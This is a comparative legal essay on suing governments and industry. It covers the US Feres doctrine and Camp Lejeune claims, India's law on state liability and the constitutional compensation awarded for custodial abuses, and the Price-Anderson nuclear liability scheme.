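Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck was off duty and riding his motorcycle home from his base for lunch when a civilian government employee, distracted by her phone, turned a government van in front of him. She pleaded guilty to a crime over his death and later said that the accident was entirely her fault. Careless driving by a government employee is the clearest case for ending immunity, but Beck's widow still lost in the lower courts because of *Feres*.

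Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Clarence Thomas agreed in their opinions on that refusal that the rule is hard to justify (Sotomayor and Thomas, 2025, *Beck v. United States*). Sotomayor still voted not to take the case, because the Court is especially reluctant to overturn its reading of a statute, which Congress can correct. Congress had considered several bills to limit *Feres* but passed none, and she urged it to look at the problem again. Thomas replied that the Court could have ruled for the widow without overturning anything, since going home for lunch was not a military activity. Justice Neil Gorsuch also wanted to hear the case. Nine months earlier the Court had turned away *Carter*, the claim of a guardsman paralysed after surgery at a military hospital.

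### What Congress has conceded

In 2017 military doctors failed to tell Richard Stayskal, a Special Forces soldier, about a growth on his lung that turned out to be cancer. *Feres* barred him from suing, so he lobbied Congress. In 2019 the House of Representatives passed a provision that would have let soldiers sue over malpractice. The final law, part of that year's defence bill, instead let them claim money from the Department of Defense. Stayskal's claim was recent enough to qualify, whereas Britain's reform had excluded the people who campaigned for it. But the department decides whether its own doctors were negligent and what to pay, and the claimant cannot take its decision to court. Both countries used substitute remedies of this kind before the 1940s. In June 2026 members of both parties proposed a similar route for sexual assault in the forces (Kime, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would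 let service members sue US military for sexual assault*).

The larger concession concerns Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina where toxic chemicals contaminated drinking water between 1953 and 1987. Jerry Ensminger, a marine who had lived there, lost his nine-year-old daughter to leukaemia. Twelve years after her death, a government study concluded that residents and workers had been exposed to harmful contaminants, and he spent the next quarter of a century campaigning. A federal judge dismissed the victims' lawsuits in 2016 because *Feres* barred the marines' claims, the discretionary function exception protected the government's decisions about the water, and a ten-year deadline in North Carolina law had passed.

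The Camp Lejeune Justice Act of 2022 removed all these obstacles for anyone who had spent at least 30 days at the base in those years, and gave them two years to claim. They had to show only that the water was at least as likely as not to have caused their illness. An early draft limited lawyers' fees to 25 percent, but Congress dropped the limit after a million-dollar lobbying campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *Marine sees finish line in Camp Lejeune fight but hurdles remain*.

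People filed about 408,000 claims. By February 2026 the government had paid 1,554 of them, or about 0.4 percent, according to figures from Mike Partain, another campaigner (WFAE, 2026). Most payments come from a quick settlement scheme with fixed sums of $100,000 to $550,000, for which only about 12 percent of claimants qualify (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Speeds Up Millions in Payouts to Some Camp Lejeune Victims*). In March the Department of Justice said it had approved 2,531 offers worth about $708 million, an average of roughly $280,000. In October President Donald Trump told a campaign rally that his administration had delivered $1 billion. He promised to settle the remaining legitimate claims if his party kept Congress, and added, "If we don't win, there's no money" (Short, 2026, *Settling with one hand, litigating with other*).

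Many claims may never succeed. In a status report that month, over 75 percent of the claims reviewed lacked enough documents (Weston, 2026, *Federal court rejects Camp Lejeune settlement calculation challenge as documentation backlog grows*). The first trial did not begin until 26 October 2026, more than four years after the law passed, and the government argued that the water had not caused the illnesses. The trial ended within days, with no date set for a ruling (Weston, 2026, *First Camp Lejeune Justice Act trial ends*). The court had also given both sides until 30 October to settle (Weston, 2026). One of the judges had calculated that trying more than a million potential claims one by one would take 1,923 years.

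### Why the outcomes differed

Parliament wrote Section 10, so it was clear that Parliament had to remove it. Judges added the *Feres* rule to a statute, so judges and legislators can each leave the problem to the other. Sotomayor treats the failure of bills in Congress as a reason to keep the rule, but failed bills are weak evidence that Congress approves of it. A bill can fail at many points even when most members support it, and each house had voted twice to let accident victims sue before the reform passed in 1946.

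The British campaigners also had fewer people to persuade. A British government controls most of the Commons' time, so ministers could keep section 10 as long as they wanted and end it within months once they changed their minds. No American official has that power, so Stayskal's supporters had to get their proposal into the annual defence bill and accept what both houses would agree to.

Pensions and other benefits fell behind damages in both countries, so the gap alone does not explain why only Britain ended its exception. The gap mattered more in Britain because ministers had justified section 10 on the basis that benefits and damages were roughly equal, and they had to answer MPs when this was no longer true. Judges in the United States had other reasons for keeping the American exception.

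Cost probably did matter, but not simply because the United States would have had to pay more. The British government expected to pay at most about £20 million a year, including legal fees, and refused to compensate past injuries. Congress accepted Camp Lejeune costs that could reach billions of dollars, according to *Settlement of Camp Lejeune case shows dilemma facing many victims* (Roll Call, 2026). But those costs covered one base, a fixed period and a two-year window for claims, whereas ending *Feres* would expose the government to claims from every base for as long as it has armed forces. Congress had made the same choice after Texas City and the Nevada tests, when it compensated victims without accepting wider liability.

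## India: the bill that lapsed and the courts that awarded compensation

India's Parliament has never passed a general law on suing the government, so it has had no exceptions like Britain's section 10 or the American *Feres* rule to repeal. An official commission recommended such a law in 1956, and the government introduced bills in 1965 and 1967, but neither passed. Claims for ordinary carelessness therefore still depend on what people could once sue the East India Company for. For worse abuses, such as deaths in police custody, people have relied since 1983 on a compensation remedy that the Supreme Court created without legislation.

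### The company behind Article 300

The East India Company, an English trading corporation chartered in 1600, came to rule much of India. When the Crown took over its territories in 1858, people with claims against the Company needed somebody else to sue, since nobody could sue the Queen in her own courts. The British Parliament let them sue the Secretary of State for India, the minister in charge, in any case where they could have sued the Company. Parliament kept this arrangement in 1915 and 1935. Article 300 of India's Constitution, which took effect in 1950, lets people sue the national government or a state government "in the like cases" as before, unless a legislature changes the rule.

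A judge hearing a claim over a 1952 road accident therefore had to ask whether the victim could have sued the East India Company, which had stopped governing in 1858. In *The State Of Rajasthan vs Mst. Vidhyawati And Another*, Chief Justice Sinha (1962) traced the chain of statutes back to that year and found the best answer in a Calcutta case of 1861.

Workers from the government dockyard at Kidderpore were carrying a piece of iron funnel down the middle of a public road when their carelessness injured one of two horses pulling a passing carriage. The Peninsular and Oriental Steam Navigation Company, which owned the carriage and horses, sued the Secretary of State. Chief Justice Barnes Peacock and two colleagues held that the Secretary of State was liable for any negligence that would have made an ordinary employer liable.

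Peacock added that no one could sue over acts done in the exercise of sovereign powers, by which he meant powers that only a sovereign, or somebody acting for one, could lawfully use. The owners of the horse had won, so the result did not depend on this remark, but Indian courts argued about it for the next century.

The Law Commission of India, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in *Liability of the State in Tort* (1956) that later judges had misread Peacock. His examples all concerned acts of state, such as a government's dealings with foreign rulers, which ordinary courts do not judge. On this reading, the immunity covers seizing a rival prince's territory but not the daily work of policemen and tax collectors.

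The Madras High Court had taken this view in a nineteenth-century case about the duty on salt. Officials raised the duty while a merchant's cargo was on its way from Bombay to Madras, and made him pay the difference. Only a government can levy customs duty, but the officials claimed to be applying ordinary law, so the court held that it could decide whether they had applied it correctly. Other courts asked whether the government had been performing a sovereign function, and the Law Commission of India complained that none of them had clearly distinguished sovereign functions from other functions.

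The Commission also pointed out that the Company had never shared the Crown's immunity. It was a corporation, and the charter of the court set up in Calcutta in 1774 expressly allowed people to sue the Company for trespass. If Article 300 preserved the Company's position, the Indian state began with less protection than the British Crown had before 1947.

### The jeep and the gold

In February 1952 Lokumal, a driver on probation with the state of Rajasthan, was bringing a jeep back from a repair shop to the Collector of Udaipur, the district's chief administrator. He hit Jagdishlal, who was walking on the footpath, and fractured his skull and backbone. Jagdishlal died three days later. His widow, Vidhyawati, and their three-year-old daughter claimed Rs 25,000.

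Rajasthan argued that the jeep served the Collector's official work and that governing a district was a sovereign function. The trial judge agreed and gave judgment against the driver alone. The High Court awarded Rs 15,000 (about $3,150 at the time) against the state as well. The Supreme Court upheld the award in 1962, about ten years after the accident.

Sinha's narrow reason was that driving a jeep home from a garage had nothing to do with sovereign powers. His broad reason was that the English immunity had never applied in India and had no place in a republic whose government ran industries and employed many people. If later judges had followed the broad reason, the Indian state would have been as liable as an ordinary employer, without any new statute.

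The Supreme Court rejected that course two and a half years later in *Kasturilal Ralia Ram Jain Vs. The State of Uttar Pradesh* (1964). The case concerned Ralia Ram, a partner in a firm of bullion dealers from Amritsar. He reached Meerut by train around midnight on 20 September 1947, five weeks after independence, with gold and silver to sell. Three constables stopped him, suspecting he had stolen the metal. They locked him up and took about 1.2 kilograms of gold and 80 kilograms of silver. He was released on bail the next day and got the silver back a month later. The head constable in charge of the police storeroom had meanwhile fled to Pakistan, and the state said he had taken the gold with him.

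Police regulations required officers to weigh the gold, list it and keep it in a locked box in the treasury. Instead, they left it in the storeroom, apparently without weighing or listing it. The Supreme Court found gross negligence, so Ralia Ram had proved everything he would have needed to prove against an ordinary employer. The trial court had valued his loss, with interest, at Rs 11,430 (about $2,400 in 1964).

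He still lost. Chief Justice P. B. Gajendragadkar, writing for a unanimous court, held that powers to arrest, search and seize property were sovereign, and that the state was not liable for carelessness in using them. He said the jeep case was different because the driver had not been using any such power. Two of the five judges had also decided the jeep case, and a third, K. N. Wanchoo, had awarded Vidhyawati compensation when he was Chief Justice of Rajasthan.

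The judges were disturbed at having to tell a citizen whose property the police had lawfully seized that he had no claim against the state. They urged the legislatures to consider a law like the British Act of 1947.

Leaving reform to the legislatures was defensible, since Article 300 expressly let them change the rule. But the judges had a choice under the old law, and they denied Ralia Ram a remedy by choosing the broad reading of Peacock's remark over the Madras court's narrow one, which the Law Commission had endorsed eight years earlier. H. M. Seervai, the Advocate-General of Maharashtra and a leading authority on the Constitution, thought they had decided the case wrongly.

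The distinction also worked badly for the most common accidents. In 1962 judges in Punjab held the government liable for an accident involving an Army truck that was delivering coal to heat a military headquarters, because any haulier could deliver coal. In the 1970s the Madras High Court held the government immune after a defence truck taking gas to a warship hit a ten-year-old boy, and the judges could only recommend a voluntary payment. The Supreme Court ruled in the 1980s that immunity does not cover negligent driving of a military truck.

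### The bill and its critics

In 1956 the Law Ministry asked the Law Commission whether India needed a version of the British Act, after the President of India raised the question. The Commission, chaired by Attorney-General M. C. Setalvad, proposed a statute in its report. The government accepted the idea but was slow to act on it.

In 1958 the honorary secretary of a tobacco merchants' association in Kaimganj, a town in Uttar Pradesh, petitioned Parliament to pass the Commission's reform, arguing that the state should have the same duties as a private employer. The Lok Sabha Committee on Petitions' *Fifth Report* (1958) records the ministry's reply that it had drafted a bill and sent it to the state governments for comment. The committee therefore made no recommendation. The government did not introduce a bill until 1965, the year after the gold case. That bill lapsed, and the government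 introduced another in May 1967.

The 1967 bill would have made the government liable for wrongs that its employees committed in their work, for dangerous property and, in some cases, for its contractors. It would probably have reversed the result in the gold case, because its police exemption covered acts to stop riots, breaches of the peace and offences against public property, not the storage of a suspect's gold. But the bill had seventeen exemptions in all, five more than the American Act. Others covered acts of state, judicial acts, the post, quarantine, and claims for defamation, malicious prosecution and malicious arrest.

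A committee of 45 members from both houses examined the bill over thirteen meetings and received sixteen submissions, half from governments and the rest from traders' associations, chambers of commerce and lawyers' bodies. It had also invited comments from trade unions and evidence from a civil liberties union, but neither appears among the respondents. When a member, Krishan Kant, proposed hearing the unions in person, the chairman thought they would have nothing to say and would be quite happy to see the government made liable. British unions had been keener on reform.

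The strongest criticism came from traders, who were among the people the bill was supposed to help and told the committee it would leave them worse off. V. S. Agarwal of the Indian Produce Association, whose evidence appears in Lok Sabha's *Joint Committee on the Government (Liability in Tort) Bill, 1967* (1969), attacked the exemption for malicious arrest and prosecution. Grain was scarce, and he said officials had used emergency powers to lock up dealers out of personal vendetta, for political reasons or simply to look busy. A spokesman for the grain dealers' federation objected to the same exemption. Agarwal's colleague R. S. Sharma argued that the bill took away rights Indians had enjoyed even under British rule.

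Many members of the committee agreed. Lok Sabha's *The Government (Liability in Tort) Bill, 1967* (1969), which contains the committee's report and minutes, records a general feeling that so many exemptions would "stultify the rights of citizens". Several members mentioned a recent incident in which police had beaten government employees inside a Delhi office building. Setalvad, by then a member of Parliament, assured them that the police exemption would not protect such behaviour. He also thought the police needed protection because they had to be more active than in the past, to which Kant replied, "Then we may turn into a Police State."

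Setalvad's main argument was that the government should be in the same position as a private employer, not a worse one, because taxpayers would pay the damages. This is a good reason not to make the state liable for everything its employees do, but a poor defence of the exemptions, which put the state in a better position than a private employer.

Seervai refused repeated invitations to come to Delhi, but Kant read his written opinion to the committee. Seervai argued that if the gold case was wrong, the state was already liable, as it had been in the jeep case. The bill would then merely restate the law, and any exemptions that reduced this liability would be unconstitutional. The Law Ministry's secretary answered that Article 300 let Parliament legislate on the subject. Setalvad said he had not considered the point and would not offer an opinion.

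Government departments objected less than their British counterparts had. K. C. Sood of the Railway Board said he was greatly concerned about the bill. He foresaw claims from trespassers and cattle owners along 50,000 kilometres of track, and complained that the authorities had once seized a locomotive to enforce a claim. The Home Ministry, responsible for policing policy, had no comment. Most state governments, which employed the police and would have paid many of the claims, were not interested. By February 1969, after several reminders, only four had sent their views. Twelve states and territories had no comment and ten had not replied. The Law Minister suggested treating silence as consent.

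The committee made three main changes to the bill to help claimants. It limited the police exemption to acts done in good faith, made the government liable for more acts that employees did on its behalf outside their normal duties, and stopped the government from shifting its liability to contractors by contract. In March 1969 it recommended that Parliament pass the bill.

The bill lapsed in December 1970, when the lower house was dissolved before Parliament had voted on it. The government's explanation was that a statute would have made the law on its liability too rigid. Any statute makes the law more rigid to some extent, and the British and American governments had accepted that. Uncertainty about the law suited the Indian government, which could afford to litigate for longer than the people suing it. But the traders also had reason to fear a fixed list of exemptions, because without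 one the courts might have gone on narrowing the immunity.

The gold case gave the Indian government a reason to introduce a bill but little reason to pass it. The minefield ruling of 1946 had disrupted the British government's handling of claims, but the Indian government had won its case and could keep relying on the ruling. Indian legislators also were not processing thousands of private claims, as members of Congress had been. The bill's remaining supporters wanted it on principle, while many of the people following it closely disliked its exemptions.

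The subject came up repeatedly in later years without result. Lok Sabha (2002) records a Law Minister's list of 45 Law Commission reports still awaiting a decision. The list begins with the sixth report, so the government had apparently stopped counting the first as pending. Asked whether India had an effective law of torts, Kapil Sibal, Law Minister in 2013 and 2014, answered "No, Madam" and said that the Law Commission was considering the matter, according to the Lok Sabha record. In 2014 the Supreme Court asked the Commission to consider a general law on public bodies, in a case about a fatal boat accident on a lake in Vadodara. The lag since 1956 is now 70 years.

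### From the Bhagalpur blindings to Rudul Sah

The courts came to award compensation for violations of the fundamental rights in the Constitution. Article 21 protects life and personal liberty, and under Article 32 anybody whose fundamental rights the state has violated can go straight to the Supreme Court. For the first thirty years, the Court used Article 32 to stop violations, for example by ordering a prisoner's release, and did not award money for them.

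In the late 1970s the Court also began to relax its rules on who could bring a case. It let lawyers, campaigners and journalists petition for people who were too poor or frightened to do so themselves, and sometimes treated a letter as a formal petition. Indians call this public interest litigation. Many scholars connect it with the Court's need to repair its reputation after the Emergency of 1975–77, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties and the Court held that detainees could not challenge their imprisonment.

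In November 1980 the *Indian Express* reported that police in Bhagalpur, a district of Bihar, had blinded about thirty suspects by piercing their eyes and pouring acid into them. Kapila Hingorani, a lawyer who had already brought a major case on prisoners held for years without trial, took up the men's case in the Supreme Court. Bihar's lawyers argued that the state would not have to pay compensation even if its police had blinded the men. Justice P. N. Bhagwati asked why the Court should not "forge new tools and devise new remedies" to protect the right to life. The Court ordered the state to pay for the men's treatment in Delhi but did not decide whether it owed them damages.

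Hingorani also represented Rudul Sah, the first person to receive damages from the Supreme Court for a breach of Article 21. A court had acquitted him in June 1968, but Bihar kept him in prison for more than fourteen years, until October 1982. The state said he had been insane, although by its own account a doctor had found him normal in 1977. He petitioned for his release, but the state freed him before the hearing, so the Court had to decide whether it could do anything else for him.

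Chief Justice Y. V. Chandrachud accepted that a claim for damages normally belonged in a civil court, where witnesses could give evidence, but here nobody could seriously dispute that the detention was illegal. Refusing to order any payment, he wrote, would amount to "lip-service" to the right to liberty. In August 1983 the Court ordered Bihar to pay Rs 30,000 on top of the Rs 5,000 it had already paid, and left Rudul Sah free to sue for more. The total of Rs 35,000 was about $3,500, or Rs 2,500 for each year of unlawful imprisonment.

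Chandrachud did not discuss the gold case, although running prisons is at least as sovereign a function as police work. For the next ten years, the Court awarded money in serious cases without explaining why immunity did not bar the awards. Campaigning organisations brought several of them. After police fired on a meeting of poor villagers at Arwal in Bihar in 1986 and killed at least 21 people, the People's Union for Democratic Rights obtained Rs 20,000 for each death. Saheli, a Delhi women's group, obtained Rs 75,000 for the mother of a nine-year-old boy who died after a police beating.

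### A letter from Nilabati Behera

The Supreme Court gave the explanation in 1993, in a case brought by Nilabati Behera. On 1 December 1987 police in Orissa took her son Suman, aged 22, into custody over a theft. The next day his body was lying on a railway line. The police said he had chewed through his ropes during the night, escaped and been hit by a train. Behera wrote to the Court, which treated her letter as a petition and asked a district judge to investigate. The judge concluded that Suman had died from injuries inflicted in custody.

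Justice J. S. Verma awarded her Rs 150,000 and set out the reasoning that Indian courts have used since:

1. Article 32 gives the Court a duty to enforce fundamental rights as well as a power to declare them.
2. Once a person is dead or has lost years in prison, money is often the only practicable way to enforce the right.
3. The state itself is strictly liable for breaching the Constitution.
4. Sovereign immunity is a defence to a claim in tort, and this is a different kind of claim.

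Money awarded on this basis is called constitutional compensation. Verma wrote that the gold case did not bar such awards, because Ralia Ram had brought an ordinary claim for the value of his goods and had not alleged a breach of his fundamental rights.

This argument stayed within precedent, since a bench of three judges could not overrule one of five. Its weak point is that the same beating is both a tort and a breach of Article 21, so whether the state is immune depends on which of the two the claimant sues for. The best reply is that the Constitution ranks above other law. A legislature can limit damages in tort, as Article 300 expressly allows, but an immunity that left nobody answerable for a death in custody would defeat Article 21. Verma's distinction therefore protects people where the Constitution is clearest, but it does not cover ordinary accidents.

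Ramanathan's survey of the Indian cases, *Tort Law in India* (2002), credits this line of decisions with recognising state liability and "denuding the defence of sovereign immunity". Its headings cover deaths in custody, police atrocities, killings in staged "encounters", illegal detention and disappearances. When India joined the main international treaty on civil rights in 1979, it declared that its law gave no enforceable right to compensation for unlawful arrest. In 1996 the Supreme Court said that this reservation had lost its relevance. That case, too, began with a letter, from the head of a legal aid organisation in West Bengal who had read newspaper reports of deaths in police cells.

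### How much is left of the gold case

Constitutional compensation did little for people with ordinary claims over damaged goods or careless officials, especially after 1978, when a constitutional amendment removed property from the list of fundamental rights. The Supreme Court considered such claims again in 1994, in the case of Nagendra Rao, who dealt in fertiliser and foodgrains in Andhra Pradesh. Officials had seized his stock in 1975 under a law against hoarding. By the time they had to give it back, it had spoiled because they had not looked after it.

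His case was almost the same as Ralia Ram's, but he won. Justice R. M. Sahai wrote that no civilised system could let the executive "play with the people of its country" and claim to be sovereign. He thought the old division between sovereign and other powers no longer had a rational basis in a state that regulated nearly everything. Yet he kept immunity for the administration of justice, the maintenance of law and order and the repression of crime. On this reasoning, a dealer could recover for fertiliser that an official had seized under economic regulations, but perhaps not for gold that a constable had seized on suspicion of theft, since that seizure was part of repressing crime.

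A 1977 Supreme Court decision had already provided a way around even that result. The Court ordered the state of Mysore to pay for a woman's jewellery that police had recovered from thieves and then lost from a police station. It relied on a criminal court's power to return property used in a trial, without deciding whether the state was liable in tort.

Justice S. Saghir Ahmad went furthest, in a case about two prisoners. Challa Ramkrishna Reddy and his father were in jail in Andhra Pradesh in May 1977, accused of murder, and had warned the police that their enemies planned to attack them. One night men got into the jail and threw bombs into their cell, killing the father and injuring the son. The family brought an ordinary civil suit alleging that the guards had been negligent, and the High Court awarded Rs 144,000. When the Supreme Court upheld the award in 2000, Ahmad wrote that the gold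 case had "paled into insignificance" and was no longer binding.

Ahmad sat on a two-judge bench, which cannot overrule a five-judge one. The prisoners' right to life under Article 21 was enough to decide the case, so lawyers for the state can still argue that his comments on the gold case were unnecessary to the decision. By the end of 2025, no bench large enough to overrule the gold case had done so. Judges no longer find it persuasive and have several ways to avoid it, but a person suing over careless police work cannot be sure that a court will use them.

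*Common Cause*, the case usually described as a retreat, fits awkwardly into this story. A campaigning organisation called Common Cause went to the Supreme Court after a newspaper reported that the petroleum minister, Satish Sharma, had been handing out petrol stations to favoured people. In 1996 the judges cancelled the grants and ordered Sharma to pay Rs 5 million in exemplary (punitive) damages. In 1999 a different bench withdrew the award on review. The judges held that nobody had proved a tort against the minister, and they saw no sense in awarding damages to the government for what its own minister had done.

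The reversal weakened a new remedy against politicians personally and discouraged judges from inventing punishments where there was no injured claimant, but it did not revive the state's immunity. Ahmad, who also wrote the 1999 judgment, remarked in it that the gold case had lost much of its force as a precedent, and he repeated the point in the Reddy case a year later.

### What the awards were worth

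The sums have risen, but the Court has never published a scale for them. These are some of the Supreme Court's awards, with dollar values at the exchange rate of the time:

| Decided | Harm | Award | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Rudul Sah: 14 years in prison after acquittal | Rs 35,000 | $3,500 |
| 1993 | Nilabati Behera: son's death in custody | Rs 150,000 | $4,800 |
| 2000 | Reddy: bomb attack on an unguarded cell | Rs 144,000 | $3,300 |
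| 2000 | Woman raped by railway employees | Rs 1,000,000 | $23,000 |
| 2018 | Nambi Narayanan: scientist arrested on false spying charges | Rs 5,000,000 | $70,000 |
| 2025 | Prisoner held over four years beyond his sentence | Rs 2,500,000 | $28,000 |
| 2025 | Constable tortured by fellow police in Kashmir | Rs 5,000,000 | $58,000 |

The clearest comparison is between the two prisoners held too long. In 2025, the prisoner whom Madhya Pradesh had failed to release received more than Rs 500,000 for each extra year, about 200 times Rudul Sah's rate. Prices had risen perhaps twentyfold in between, so the later rate was still roughly ten times as high after inflation. Narayanan, a rocket engineer, spent 50 days in custody and received twice as much as the Madhya Pradesh prisoner. The judges were also compensating him for a ruined career and public disgrace, but the Court has never explained how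 it weighs those harms against a poor prisoner's lost years.

*Legal lacunae*, a DNA editorial on the Vadodara boat case, complained that without a statute the courts had used different standards to set awards after road, rail and water accidents, fires and gas leaks. *Fair Compensation and Accountability* (Sinha and Choudhury, 2023), a paper from the Prime Minister's economic advisory council, makes a similar complaint about the size of awards. It begins with an eleven-year-old girl who drowned in the Teesta river in 2014 when a dam released water without warning. A court found the public power company negligent and awarded her parents Rs 500,000, about $8,000 at the time. The paper argues that India needs punitive damages and a stronger law of torts.

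The constitutional route's main advantage is speed. Rudul Sah received his money within a year of leaving prison, and Nilabati Behera waited a little over five years after her son's death. Nagendra Rao, who brought an ordinary suit over his fertiliser, waited 19 years for a final judgment, and the Reddy family waited 23.

The Supreme Court has limited the shortcut to cases where the facts are clear. In 1999 it held that the High Court in Orissa should not have awarded damages to the families of people electrocuted by power lines, because the electricity company disputed the facts and only a civil trial could settle them. In 2006 it refused to compensate a man who alleged illegal detention and torture, saying that judges should use the remedy only where a violation was gross and beyond dispute. These limits are reasonable, since judges who decide on written statements cannot easily tell who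 is lying. But they favour victims whose cases have already attracted an official inquiry, and they make compensation hardest to win when police beat a suspect without witnesses.

Public regulators have also escaped liability. A fire at the Uphaar cinema in Delhi in 1997 killed 59 people. An association of the victims' families sued, and the Delhi High Court divided liability among the cinema's owners, the city, the police licensing authority and the electricity board. In 2011 the Supreme Court cleared the city and the police of liability, reasoning that a public authority was not liable for careless licensing unless it had acted in bad faith. It also cut the compensation for each adult victim from Rs 1.8 million to Rs 1 million. American victims of poor regulation face a similar obstacle in the discretionary function exception, though that exception is set out in a statute.

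Compensation came slowest where the state had hidden a large number of killings. In 1995 Jaswant Singh Khalra, a human rights activist, used cremation ground records in Punjab to show that police had secretly disposed of bodies during their campaign against Sikh militants. Police officers abducted and murdered him that year. Federal investigators then found 2,097 such cremations in one district. The Supreme Court passed the question of compensation to the National Human Rights Commission, a public body that investigates abuses. By 2012, 16 years after the Court took up the case, the Commission had awarded about Rs 279 million to the families of 1,513 people it could identify, an average of Rs 185,000 each, or less than $4,000. The old rule on sovereign functions would have denied the families this compensation.

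In India, as with the Collinsville raids in the United States, publicity about particular injuries led directly to legal change. The *Indian Express* reported the blindings in late 1980, and the Court first awarded damages less than three years later. The number of victims mattered less than newspaper coverage, a lawyer willing to petition and a court that had recently made petitioning easy. Ordinary negligence injures far more people but produced no comparable scandal, and neither Parliament nor a large enough bench has settled the law on it.

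## Nuclear power and Bhopal: liability rules for private industry before and after disaster

Private companies never had sovereign immunity, but the people they injured still needed a defendant that could pay and, usually, proof that it had been careless. The American nuclear industry raised the problem of payment with Congress before any commercial reactor had started up, and got a liability law in 1957. India's chemical industry faced new liability rules only after a gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984. The nuclear law has supporters among people who write about AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), for example, suggests copying parts of it.

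### What the nuclear companies wanted

In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors, which until then had belonged to the government. That year Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, warned legislators that an accident could cost more than the assets of any contractor or insurer. He thought companies should buy whatever insurance they could get and the government should cover the rest. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan 1997), a history of early nuclear regulation, covers the three years of bargaining that followed.

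Insurers had no record of nuclear accidents to set a price from. In 1955 a group of insurance executives reported that the possible catastrophe, though remote, was more serious than anything then known in industry. No single insurer could carry the risk, so by May 1956 they had formed three pools that together offered at least $60 million of cover for each plant. No American industry had previously been able to buy more than $15 million. The insurers considered this their share of the problem and thought that covering a larger catastrophe was someone else's responsibility.

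The electricity companies then made their plans depend on a law. In 1955 Hudson Searing, president of Consolidated Edison in New York, said that the lack of insurance would not hold up his company's reactor. A year later he said the company would build it but would not load the fuel until somebody solved the problem. In March 1957 McCune told Congress that, without a law, General Electric would stop work on the Dresden power station in Illinois. Chet Holifield, a California congressman, complained that the same companies had campaigned for private ownership and were now "becoming a little coy".

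### A worst case and a round number

The Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, proposed that the government cover all damage beyond what private insurance covered, with no limit. Its staff argued that any limit would be arbitrary and might leave victims without full compensation. Clinton Anderson, a senator and former insurance executive who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, doubted that Congress would agree to "a blank check". His staff director suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion, and Anderson accepted the figure.

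Anderson's bill died in 1956, when the parties disagreed over a separate plan for government-built reactors. While he waited to try again, he asked the AEC how much damage an accident could do. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory did most of the resulting study, which the AEC published in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*. They considered a reactor about thirty miles from a major city that had been running for 180 days. If half of the radioactive material in its core escaped in the worst weather, it could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. In the best conditions, the same release would kill nobody and cause $500,000 in damage.

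The researchers could not say how likely a major release was. The few experts willing to guess put the chance at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The report warned that such numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

The $500 million Anderson proposed and the insurers' $60 million would together have paid for 8 percent of the worst-case property damage. Congress kept the $500 million figure anyway. The AEC's chairman stressed how unlikely the accident was, while Holifield cited the billions of dollars at stake and voted against the bill in committee.

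Anderson used the industry's need for a liability law to win changes the AEC had resisted. In 1956 the agency had let a company start building an experimental reactor in Michigan despite its own safety advisers' doubts, and had at first tried to keep their report confidential. Anderson added clauses to the liability bill that gave the advisory committee a permanent legal basis, made its reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC accepted them because it wanted the rest of the bill.

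The House struggled to keep enough members in the chamber for the debate, then passed the bill on a voice vote. President Eisenhower signed it on 2 September 1957, and it became known as the Price-Anderson Act, after Anderson and his House colleague Melvin Price. The country's first large civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up that December. Companies had brought about the reform by threatening not to build nuclear plants. It came three years after McCune's warning, much faster than any general waiver of government immunity, and before any accident at a commercial reactor had affected the public.

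### From government money to industry money

The 1957 Act divided the cost of an accident into layers:

1. Private insurance paid the first $60 million.
2. The government paid the next $500 million.
3. Above $560 million, nobody had to pay anything.

The protection covered anyone who might be legally responsible, including the reactor's designers and suppliers. Victims therefore need to claim only against the operator, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the nuclear regulator. In 1966 Congress also made claims easier to prove. After a serious enough accident, victims have to show their injury, its cost and its link to the radiation, but not that anyone was at fault.

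In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's layer with the industry's own money. If an accident used up the private insurance, owners would have to pay up to $5 million towards the damage for each large reactor in the country. In November 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, licensed the 80th large reactor. Eighty payments of $5 million came to $400 million, which together with private insurance, now $160 million, made $560 million. The government therefore no longer had to pay anything for accidents at large reactors. Since then the cap has risen with the size of the industry's pool.

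The NRC's July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current figures. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, for which owners pay an average of about $1.5 million a year. If an accident costs more, each owner owes up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors in the scheme, that comes to about $15 billion. A 5 percent surcharge could bring the total to more than $16 billion.

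Any payment beyond that would need congressional approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress has promised to consider what further help is necessary, but victims of the worst accident would still depend on a special act, as the Texas City victims did.

The scheme's one serious test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers paid evacuated families' living expenses, compensated more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. They paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs, which was well within the first layer of coverage.

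Damage from a worse accident could exceed the whole pool. Arceneaux and colleagues collected the estimates that American reactor owners had made for their licence renewals, which put the costs outside the plant at $6 billion to $57 billion for the most extreme accidents. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage.

The original Act had an expiry date, so Congress has had to reconsider it about every decade. When Congress renewed it in 1988, nine years after Three Mile Island and two after Chernobyl, it raised each reactor's maximum payment from $5 million to $63 million. The accidents may well have influenced the amount, but the Act had been due for renewal in 1987 regardless. The 2021 draft report recommended a ten-year extension, so that Congress could then review new reactor designs and the number of plants closing. In 2024 Congress extended the Act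 to the end of 2065.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say that the cap lets the industry avoid the full cost of a major accident and so distorts the energy market in its favour. Supporters reply that the scheme guarantees compensation that ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or might provide more slowly. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports both views without endorsing either.

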